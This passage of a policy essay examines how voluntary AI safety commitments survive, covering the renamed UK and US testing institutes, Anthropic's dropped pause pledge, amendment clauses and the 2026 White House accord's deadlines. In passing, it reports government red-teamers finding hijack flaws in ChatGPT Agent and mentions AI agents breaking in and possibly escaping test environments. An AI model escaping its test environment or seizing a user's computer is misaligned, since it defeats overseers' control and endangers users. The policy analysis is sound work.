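If customers and insurers would respond to a departure by withdrawing $8 million in business, none of the three companies would leave in any row of the table. Companies that don't sign the EU's Code of Practice can expect extra scrutiny, which has a similar effect.

Having different reasons spreads the risk. Suppose each reason has a 20% chance of collapsing within five years, independently of the others.

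| | Three different reasons | One shared reason |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies stay | 0.8³ ≈ 51% | 80% |
| At least one company stays | 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99% | 80% |

A coalition that agrees only on the requirement is more likely to lose a member than one that also agrees on the reasons, but much less likely to lose everyone. This trade-off suits a law, which needs only a majority to survive. It suits a voluntary accord among competitors less well, because one departure can make the promise more expensive for those who remain.

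Voluntary commitments also depend on the government they were made to. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden White House, and reported the answers in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company that declined to comment may still have kept its promises, and FedScoop points out that it was never clear that the pledge was the only reason for the companies' safety work.

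### The renamed institutes

In 2025, the British and American governments both changed their stated reasons for testing AI but carried on testing. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

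In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Its new tasks included supporting American innovation, but also testing commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025, both companies described continuing work with both institutes. OpenAI wrote that the American testers had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could use them to take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on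 its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that attacks by government testers had led it to restructure some safeguards.

These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show whether the terms of the agreements changed. But testing clearly continued after the renaming, probably because checking for cyber and biological dangers served both the old purpose and the new one. Britain's institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

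People who had supported the institutes because they worried about unfair AI got less of what they wanted, because the work on fairness could not be justified on security grounds. Britain said bias was no longer a focus. In March 2025, Wired reported that the American institute's new instructions to its research partners had dropped references to AI fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

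In June 2026, the president signed the order behind the White House's unpublished testing framework. The order created a voluntary 30-day review before release but did not let the government block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Outsiders can see that the government still tests models, but without the framework's text they can't compare its tests with those of 2024.

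### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, though it still regards catastrophic risk, the reason for the pledge, as a serious danger. According to Time, the company now promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader of the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

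Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest security without government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

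In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, welcomed the greater openness. But he told Time the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

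The argument from competition is less persuasive because Anthropic had foreseen competition. A 2025 version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic had this narrower remedy but chose a broader one. It can fairly answer that it would have been wrong to keep a promise to pause after coming to think a pause would be harmful, and that it announced the change openly. Even so, other parties should be wary of relying on a pledge that the company making it can change on its own.

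If developers fear pausing alone, drafters can make the duty to pause conditional on others accepting it. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 parties, representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it covered, to join before it could take effect. A pause rule could start to apply once the developers of most frontier models had accepted it. Developers would still need a way to check that their rivals had paused, and American companies might need an antitrust waiver.

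### Clauses for changing the text

Parties are less likely to leave a text if they can change the part that no longer suits them. Existing rules offer a model for each of the main ways to allow such changes.

| Tool | Existing clause |
|---|---|
| Review date | ISO's members review each International Standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. |
| Separately amendable part | The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, without reopening the rest of the Act. |
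| Version number | Under the EU's Code of Practice, each update of a signatory's safety framework must carry a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why it changed. |
| Interim guidance | Providers may use the EU's Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. |
| Withdrawal notice | A country that leaves the Council of Europe's AI convention must keep complying for at least three months after giving notice. |
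| Rule on reopening | At W3C, which writes web standards, a chair may reopen a decision when somebody presents new information. |

Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate revision of the EU Code, particularly as new standards emerge, but the Act sets no date. Signatories have a firmer duty to assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, checking whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. A company can thus update its own methods every year while the common text stays the same.

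The outcome of a failed review matters more than how often reviews take place. An ISO standard stays in force until ISO's members decide otherwise. A text with a sunset clause expires unless somebody renews it, so a single opponent may be able to end it just by delaying the renewal. The American law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, despite support from both parties. Congress revived it in November, after companies had gone six weeks without its protection. A coalition whose members have different reasons should normally avoid sunset clauses, because Ana, Ben and Carla would have to reach agreement again at every renewal.

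Parts that can be amended separately work best for details that will date quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, and they have repeatedly brought deadlines forward this way. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Drafters of an AI standard could similarly put test methods in an annex and keep the duty to test in the main text. Thresholds are harder to place, because if they are in the annex, a majority could turn a duty Ben accepted into one he never would have accepted.

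Interim guidance lets parties start before they settle everything, but it can stay in force longer than intended. The International Accounting Standards Board issued an interim standard on insurance contracts in 2004, and the full replacement took effect only in 2023.

A notice period gives the other parties time to adapt and can keep a party bound until its leadership changes. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The agreement barred parties from giving notice during its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States didn't leave until 4 November 2020. Trump's successor rejoined the following February, after the country had been outside for only 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired and only the one-year notice period still applied.

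W3C's rule on new information would suit a committee that agrees only on the requirement, with one addition about reasons:

> The parties shall review clause 5 every two years, and it shall stay in force until they agree to change it. A party may propose a change if it presents new evidence about the effects or cost of testing. A party may replace its own reason in Annex A at any time, and this shall not reopen clause 5.

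Under this rule, Ana's new chief executive could delete the warning about runaway AI but couldn't demand a vote on whether runaway AI is real. If he had evidence that the tests miss most faults, he could propose a change. The parties do risk paying for useless tests if a requirement stays in force after every reason for it has gone. Evidence about cost should usually prevent that.

### The White House accord after three months

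On 3 December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and representatives of the six companies behind the White House accord met and agreed on the first dates for carrying it out. The table is based on the White House statement as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and, for the roadmap, in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

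| Date | What each company should do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

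Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit.

The dates are also in an awkward order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards the auditors will apply are due. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, so their first review may cover little more than whether the team and the auditor exist.

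The January standards must first define what the controls have to prevent. The accord rules out access "in unintended ways", while the December statement refers to access "in unexpected ways". After a year of break-ins by AI agents, a developer might well expect a model to try to escape its test environment. If the model succeeded, the access would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The statement also names cybersecurity and biosecurity as critical areas but omits chemical threats, which the accord lists. The statement may be a loose summary, since "including" leaves room for other areas, but an auditor needs to know which wording to use.

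It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one minimum standard. "Internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own, in which case a company with weak controls could pass its audit while one with stronger controls fails. A common minimum would be more useful to buyers and regulators, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and they would find little guidance in the accord's brief statement of purpose.

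It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an auditor. OpenAI's four evaluators have different jobs. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goodfire's researchers will help debug models during training, and their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own staff, though they will also publish findings. People who help fix a system are poorly placed to audit it. If evaluators don't qualify, OpenAI may need to hire another firm by the end of December.

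Auditors' competence also needs a standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from an accreditation rule. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so accreditation alone would not be enough. The standards could also require auditors to state which methods they used and what those methods can't detect.

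The companies and the government must also decide who sees the results. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials remained able to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would suit Ben, who wants the government to know about weaknesses without hackers learning of them. It would help Carla less, because her buyers would have to trust a report they couldn't read.

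Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Clayton said any wrongdoing would be a matter for the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, and the group's final report should cover standards for advanced models (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

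Nobody has announced who will maintain the standards once the task force finishes. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window. That window closes on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the standards are due. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum could also keep the official text, number its versions and receive notice from any company that wants to leave. But the companies would then be keeping the record of their own promises, unless the government or an outside host held a copy.
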